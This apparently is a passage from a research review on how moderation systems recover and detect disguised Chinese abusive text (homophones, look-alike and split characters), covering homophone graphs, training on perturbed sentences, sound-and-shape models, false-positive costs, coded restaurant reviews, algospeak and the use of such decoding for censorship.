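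A system needs information about sound to catch 形吧. *Breaking the Cloak!* provides this with a homophone graph, a network that links Chinese characters that sound alike. Two characters are linked if they share a reading, ignoring tone, or if their readings differ only by a common accent confusion, such as n and l. The graph for the main test has 3,613 characters and 141,683 links.

The program also has a list of 387 toxic words in their original spelling. The researchers corrected entries that were themselves disguised, such as 辣鸡 (*làjī*, "spicy chicken") for 垃圾 (*lājī*, "rubbish"), so the program would restore the plain word.

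To see how this works with a harmless word, suppose the list contains only 压力 (*yālì*, "pressure") and the post begins 鸭梨好大 ("the pear is so big"). The program compares each pair of neighbouring characters with the listed word:

| Pair in the post | First character connected to 压 (*ya*)? | Second character connected to 力 (*li*)? | Possible match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 鸭梨 (*ya li*) | yes | yes | yes |
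| 梨好 (*li hao*) | no | no | no |
| 好大 (*hao da*) | no | no | no |

A language model then calculates the log probability of the sentence with each spelling. If it gave −31 for the sentence with "pear" and −24 for the one with "pressure", the program would restore 压力, because −24 is higher. In "I bought a pear", the scores might be −18 and −27, and the pear would stay. (These numbers are made up.)

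This context check cut the share of characters that the program wrongly changed in the test sentences from about 19% to 0.18%. Without the check, the errors often came from very short banned words.

On a second test set, matching without the context check was right 86% of the time, probably in part because the list had only 115 words. The need for the check therefore depends heavily on the list.

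A wrong change can do harm by putting a banned word into a sentence that didn't contain one. The paper doesn't report how many harmless sentences this affected. Some mistakes matter less. In one sentence, 女生 (*nǚshēng*, "girls") was disguised as 女省. The character 省 is usually pronounced *shěng* but can also be *xǐng*, so the program restored 女性 (*nǚxìng*, "women").

The method can handle other substitutions if someone supplies a suitable graph. When the researchers replaced the homophone graph with one of similar-looking characters, the program scored 95 out of 100 on restoring whole sentences, compared with 68 for a general spelling corrector. When they used a homophone graph covering nearly 21,000 characters, the F1 for restoring whole sentences fell only from 70% to 68%, so the graph doesn't have to be tailored to the test.

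But the method requires the disguised word and the original to have the same number of characters, so it can't handle split characters or contractions such as 酱紫 for 这样子. It also doesn't cover emojis or substitutes from other languages. Finally, it shares the weakness of all word lists. *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026) notes that such lists take little compute but depend heavily on coverage.

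Three people also checked 200 restored sentences and found no disguise left in 89% of them, compared with 77% for the spelling corrector. They checked only for remaining disguises, so a sentence could pass even if the program had turned an innocent word into an insult.

None of these tests measured whether restoring the words improved moderation verdicts. The best evidence that it does is still GPT-4o-mini's improvement with the three-step prompt in *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*.

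### Training on disguised sentences

Developers can train a model to give the same verdict on the plain and disguised versions of a text, instead of restoring the text first. *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces HED-COLD, a collection of 10,000 disguised sentences built for this purpose. The original sentences come from COLD, a collection of offensive and harmless Chinese posts about race, gender and region.

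The researchers chose realistic substitutes from the suggestions of Google's Chinese typing software, entering both pinyin and codes based on a character's structure. They then reordered parts of some sentences and discarded versions whose meaning had changed too much, which they defined as a cosine similarity below 0.6 between the vectors of the original and altered sentences. People who checked a sample of the remaining sentences judged that 96% had kept their meaning and tone.

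Almost half of the sentences, 4,887, are harmless. In one, a thin man says he has been struggling to reach a certain weight, with 奋斗 (*fèndòu*, "strive") written as 粪逗 ("dung" and "tease"). As in Lee and colleagues' Korean data, odd spelling alone therefore doesn't show whether a sentence is harmful.

During training, the model judges and interprets an original sentence, then learns to give the same answer for the disguised version. Wu and colleagues call this "homophone-aware pretraining", but it fine-tunes models that have already learned Chinese. They used 7,000 disguised sentences and 25,726 plain ones. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of models trained this way with that of models trained only on the plain sentences.

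| Model | Plain text, plain training | Plain text, with disguises | Disguised text, plain training | Disguised text, with disguises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.3 | 82.1 | 52.4 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 82.7 | 72.3 | 85.8 |
| BERT | 81.5 | 82.2 | 80.7 | 82.8 |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 82.4 | 83.8 | 81.4 | 83.7 |

The two Qwen models improved greatly, but mostly for reasons unrelated to homophones. Before the new training, disguises had lowered their scores by only one to four points, so there was little loss to recover. They also improved by 9 and 26 points on plain text. When Wu and colleagues left out the homophones but kept the rest of the method, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 80.2% on disguised text, up from 72.3% originally. BERT and Chinese RoBERTa, which are older and smaller, started with much higher scores and gained only about two points on disguised text.

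The paper emphasises F1 over accuracy and reports that Qwen2.5-7B's F1 on disguised text rose from 0.653 to 0.876. These two scores don't seem comparable. Given the reported accuracy, they are possible only if the class being scored made up about 40% of the sentences in the first case and 60% in the second. Most likely, the first score is for offensive sentences and the second is for harmless ones. If so, the F1 for offensive sentences rose to about 0.83, which is still a large improvement.

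On the same assumption, the share of harmless sentences that Qwen2.5-7B wrongly flagged fell from about 26% to 19% in plain text and from 24% to 16% in disguised text. These rates are still high, but the training didn't make the model overcorrect, as GPT-4o-mini did after fine-tuning on only ten examples. One sentence that Qwen2.5-7B still wrongly flagged said that East Asians like faces with baby fat. It used a disguised word for East Asians and wrote 婴儿肥 ("baby fat") as 婴儿废. Wu and colleagues think the model had become too sensitive to disguised words about race.

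Their stronger evidence comes from the sentences that Xiao and colleagues had disguised with a different program. Training on HED-COLD raised the macro F1 of six models on these sentences by 0.07 to 0.17. Mistral, for example, rose from 0.547 to 0.718. The gains on the plain versions were 0.02 or less, so most of the improvement here was in handling disguises.

All six models then scored slightly higher on the disguised sentences than on the plain ones. Disguising a sentence shouldn't make it easier to judge, so the models may have used some feature of the disguise as a clue. For example, offensive sentences probably contained more of the listed words that the program replaced.

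Both tests used homophones generated by a program, so the real comments Guo and colleagues collected would probably be harder. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the trained model classified a rare homophone for a slang insult as harmless. They didn't test split characters or inverted text, and they left emojis and distorted characters to future work.

### Building sound and shape into the model

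Researchers had tried a more direct solution before chat models became common. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *ChineseBERT*, gave their model three kinds of information about every character. One vector represented the character itself, a second came from small images of it in three fonts, and a third came from the letters and tone of its pinyin. The model joined the three and compressed them into a single vector:

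combined vector = W × [character; image; pinyin]

The brackets join the vectors end to end, and W is a table of weights learned in training. 行 and 形 would have different character and image vectors but the same pinyin vector when both are read *xíng*, so the model's input would directly encode that they sound alike. The program that supplied the pinyin used context to choose the right reading of characters such as 行.

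Sun and colleagues built ChineseBERT to improve ordinary language understanding, and didn't test it on disguised text. Its gains were often small. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the smaller version scored 79.6%, compared with 79.3% for the best competing model.

To handle altered text, Su, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained *RoCBert*, which also combines meaning, sound and shape, to treat a sentence and its artificially altered versions alike. It outperformed other models on five language tasks under three automatic methods of attack, without doing worse on ordinary text. It was also the best at detecting toxic posts that people had altered by hand, which is a better test of disguises it hadn't seen in training. WeChatAI's *RoCBert* comes with a harmless example, ba黎系＿国的首都, which is a disguised version of "Paris is the capital of ＿". The first syllable of Paris is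 in pinyin, 系 replaces 是 ("is"), and the model has to fill in France.

In *RoChBert*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) added information about sound and shape when fine-tuning an existing model, rather than training a new one from scratch. They report that this lowered the success rates of two kinds of attack by 59% and 39%, while accuracy stayed at 93%. These attacks searched automatically for changes that would fool the model, so the figures can't be compared directly with the detection rates for homophones or split characters.

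The general-purpose models now used as moderators don't appear to have separate inputs for sound and shape. One obstacle is that adding these inputs changes the model's structure. Sun and colleagues couldn't start from an existing BERT, so they had to train ChineseBERT from scratch, and doing that with a current chat model would be extremely expensive. Research on such inputs continues in small models such as *CNM-BERT*, which uses component formulas.

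Developers can give large models similar information without changing the models' structure, by adding pinyin to the prompt or presenting the post as an image. Neither has helped consistently. Unlike the inputs in ChineseBERT and RoCBert, pinyin in a prompt is just more text, and the model has to work out which syllable belongs to which character. Wang and colleagues also found that warning models about disguised text helped little on average.

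## What does it cost to flag unusual writing?

A platform can catch more disguised abuse by treating odd spelling as suspicious, but many people write that way for harmless reasons. They may be joking with friends, warning other customers about a restaurant, talking about suicide or sex, or criticising a government that censors them. Flagging their posts does more harm than the error rates of moderation models suggest.

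### Restaurant reviews in code

Chinese-speaking customers sometimes write Google Maps reviews that other Chinese speakers can decode but business owners can't understand with machine translation. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* suggests they do this because open criticism can bring social pressure or retaliation. The researchers read 5,391 Chinese reviews of American restaurants and found coded language in only 19, or 0.35%.

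To find more examples, they searched a much larger collection for known coded expressions, added any new ones they found, and repeated the search until they found no more. This gave them 7,744 labelled reviews, 900 of them coded. The table shows their seven types of code, and a review can count under more than one.

| Type | Example | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Homophone that is also an ordinary phrase | 炒鸡 (*chǎo jī*, "fried chicken") for 超级 (*chāojí*, "super") | 333 |
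| Homophone that makes no sense as written | 灰常 (*huī cháng*, "grey often") for 非常 (*fēicháng*, "very") | 292 |
| Latin letters or phonetic symbols | rmb for 人民币 (*rénmínbì*, the Chinese currency) | 200 |
| Emoji | emojis for "spicy chicken" (*làjī*) for 垃圾 (*lājī*, "rubbish") | 48 |
| Apparent nonsense | a string of mostly Latin letters that the researchers couldn't decode | 47 |
| Look-alikes and split characters | 口乞 for 吃 (*chī*, "eat") | 34 |
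| Sounds of another language | 古德 (*gǔdé*, "old virtue") for English "good" | 7 |

Split characters and look-alikes seem to be rare in these reviews, although the search probably favoured homophones because the researchers added a homophone dictionary to their list. The most frequent coded expression, 滴 (*dī*, "drip"), hides nothing important. Reviewers use it in place of the particle 的 (*de*) 102 times, often to sound cute. Of the 184 expressions, 111 appear only once.

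The researchers asked five models whether each review contained coded language. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1, 0.78, with a recall of 0.79 and a precision of 0.77. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92% of the coded reviews, but a third of its flags were wrong.

Even DeepSeek-V3.2's precision would be much lower on ordinary reviews, because coded reviews are rarer there than in the test set, where they made up 12%. If the researchers tested it on all 7,744 reviews, its scores imply that it flagged about 3.1% of the uncoded ones. At these rates, it would find 15 of the 19 coded restaurant reviews but also flag about 167 uncoded ones, so only 8% of its flags would be correct. Its true precision would probably be somewhat higher, because the search had filled the test set with uncoded reviews that looked coded.

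Models also had to predict each review's star rating. GPT-5-mini's mean squared error (the average squared difference between predicted and actual stars) was 0.68 on coded reviews and 0.65 when the researchers replaced each coded expression with a placeholder, so the model seems to have gotten almost no information about the rating from the coded words. Decoding the expressions lowered its error to 0.55. Decoding helped Llama 3.1 8B more, lowering its error from 1.30 to 0.89, but it didn't help DeepSeek-V3.2.

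### Avoiding rules that may not exist

In English, people write "seggs" for "sex" and "unalive" for "kill" or "die by suicide". Adam Aleksic said in an interview for WILL's *From cool to selfie to slay, linguist's book explores evolution of language* that "unalive" caught on in a TikTok mental health community whose members wanted to tell their stories and share resources. A moderation model that treated the word as a sign of evasion could therefore flag people who are offering or looking for help.

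Many of these writers believe that platforms suppress certain words, but YouTube, Meta and TikTok deny having lists of such words, according to BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025). In August 2025, during protests in the United States against immigration raids, thousands of users posted about a nonexistent music festival in Los Angeles. "Music festival" was code for the protests, which they thought platforms were hiding. Aleksic found no evidence that platforms were doing so. He thinks that people engaged with the coded videos because they enjoyed being in on the secret, and that the videos' popularity then convinced users that the censorship was real.

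Evidence for such a belief is easy to find in the data. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) tested whether TikTok shows one side of a political dispute to fewer people. In April 2026, they recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts. When they treated all 556,946 readings as independent, they found a difference between the sides that would occur by chance less than once in 10¹⁴⁰ times.

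But a video's view count at noon is almost the same as at eleven, and videos from one account share much of their audience. When the researchers compared accounts instead of view-count readings, the difference disappeared. Their results rule out moderate or large differences between the two sides on Trump and on Israel and Palestine, but not small ones. The researchers didn't test whether TikTok demotes individual posts or particular words.

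Users have some reason to suspect that platforms suppress posts. BBC News cites documents leaked in 2019 in which TikTok told moderators to suppress posts by people who were "ugly", poor, disabled or LGBTQ+, a practice TikTok said it had already ended. Meta openly reduced the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle has found that its coverage of Nazi history and terrorism often triggers automated flags, according to the Press Council of South Africa's *The other side of content moderation*. When a post does badly, the user usually can't tell whether the cause was a rule, a mistake or a lack of interest.

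Avoiding words also causes problems for readers. Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill "unalive"*, points out that some people use filters to hide posts about distressing subjects, and that these filters fail when others write "grape" for "rape". After TikTok removed several of his videos, the comedian Alex Pearlman called Jeffrey Epstein "the Island Man". He told BBC News that much of his audience wouldn't know whom he meant.

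### A visit to the noodle museum

In November 2026, a Japanese user of X posted photos from the Cupnoodles Museum in Yokohama, and X locked the account for 12 hours. *Automated flagging causes Japanese speakers on X to get penalized* (Sada, 2026) reports that X cited its rule against non-consensual nudity. Other users suspected that the word for "noodle", ヌードル (*nūdoru*), triggered the lock because its first three characters spell ヌード (*nūdo*), "nude".

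This explanation comes from users, not X, and an image classifier could have misjudged the photos instead. If the users are right, the software made the same kind of mistake as a filter that blocks "assistance" because it contains a banned word. When the user warned others about the lock, they wrote the museum's name as カップ◯ードル, with a circle in place of ヌ. A moderation model that treats disguised words as suspicious might flag that warning too, even though the user disguised "noodle" because of an apparent false positive.

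### False alarms in a million posts

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when harmful posts are rare. Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 1% are harmful, and all the harmful ones contain split characters. The number of posts flagged is then:

harmful posts caught = 10,000 × detection rate

harmless posts flagged = 990,000 × false-positive rate

The table uses the rates that *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* gives for GPT-4o-mini before and after the fine-tuning that made the model overcorrect.

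| Method | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Correct flags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 5,901 | 26,829 | 18 |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 8,713 | 39,501 | 18 |
| Three-step prompt | about 9,730 | about 31,700 | 23 |
| Fine-tuned on ten examples | 9,813 | 302,841 | 3 |

Fine-tuning catches 3,912 more harmful posts than the standard prompt but wrongly flags 276,012 more harmless ones, or about 71 for each additional harmful post caught. The three-step prompt, which has the model restore the original words before judging them, catches nearly as many harmful posts as fine-tuning and adds a little over one false alarm for each additional catch over the standard prompt. If a reviewer needed 30 seconds per flag, checking every flag would take about 270 hours with the standard prompt and 2,600 after fine-tuning.

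The problem is much less visible in the test data because nearly half the sentences are toxic. With that mix, about 95% of flags would be correct before fine-tuning and 75% afterwards.

The calculation depends on several assumptions. On a real platform, some harmful posts would be spelled normally and others would be disguised in other ways. If 10% of posts were harmful instead of 1%, 71% of flags would be correct with the standard prompt and 26% after fine-tuning. The false-positive rates come from a collection made for studying abuse. Its harmless sentences may be more contentious than ordinary posts, so the real rates could be lower.

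The harmless sentences were also in their original spelling, so the calculation leaves out disguised harmless posts. If these were as common as coded language in the restaurant reviews, there would be about 3,500 of them. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged an estimated 37% of the harmless items in the Chouxiang benchmark by Lin and colleagues. At that rate, it would flag about 1,300 of these posts. That would add little to the total, but the people who write this way would have more than a third of their harmless posts flagged, compared with under 3% for everyone else. A platform that monitored only its overall false-positive rate could easily miss this difference.

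### Protection and censorship

Better recovery of the original text would prevent some of these mistakes, because a model that can read a joke has less reason to flag it for its spelling. It would also help protect people from abuse that they can read but a moderation model can't. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) reports that extremists use coded language both to avoid moderation and to recognise one another. It examined comments under a TikTok video of Elon Musk's speech at Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration celebrations and found emojis, numbers and symbols that referred to neo-Nazi ideas or insulted ethnic groups. Some users explained to others how to use them.

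One video, chosen because it was popular, doesn't show how common such comments are. Many of these codes aren't altered spellings, so there is no original word to restore. To interpret an emoji with a second, racist meaning, a model must have learned the code or infer it from context.

The main objection to better recovery is that it also helps censors. The program in *Breaking the Cloak!* looks for homophones of whatever words are on its list, so a government could replace the insults on that list with political slogans. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, argues that AI censorship suffers from an "authoritarian data problem". Repression makes people say less and write in code, which leaves fewer clear examples of dissent for training a model. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, sees this weakness as a source of hope. A model that could decode homophones it had never seen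 would remove part of that weakness.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI already does much of the censorship work in China. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship systems to smaller companies. But Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for content censors and concluded that the systems still need people for cultural and political judgement, though they expect this need to shrink.

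A leaked dataset shows that some of this work has moved beyond keyword lists. It contains 133,000 items and prompts for classifying and ranking sensitive content with language models, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). The examples in TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* include a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against corrupt police. Such posts needn't contain any banned word, so a model has to judge them by their meaning. The leak doesn't show how well the system reads disguised text.

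Censorship may also be uneven across languages. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) reports that the models tested still wrote hate speech, which Chinese law forbids, when asked in Kazakh and Mongolian. However, the study tested what chat models refuse to write, and the government may use other models to monitor posts.

Researchers who publish collections of disguised text acknowledge the conflict. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* warns that others could use its results to censor legitimate speech, and calls for responsible deployment. The researchers who collected the coded reviews acknowledge that decoding a message can go against its writer's wishes. They chose public reviews partly because the risk was low, and they did not try to identify anyone.

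Law advises Chinese citizens on Western platforms to write plainly so that censors can't collect their coded language as training data. By the same reasoning, publishing a dataset of disguised political posts could do more harm than publishing one of disguised restaurant reviews. Keeping all such datasets private would hinder outside researchers who want to protect the targets of abuse more than it would hinder large Chinese companies, which have their own posts and reviewers.

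Censors may also gain less from accurately decoding obfuscated text than ordinary platforms do. A censor who doesn't mind deleting harmless posts can block odd spellings outright, whereas a platform that wants to keep jokes written that way has to work out what they mean. But Chinese companies also want to keep their users, and human reviewers cost money. A model that decodes homophones accurately would make their censorship cheaper and less disruptive, even if it deleted no more dissent than a cruder filter.
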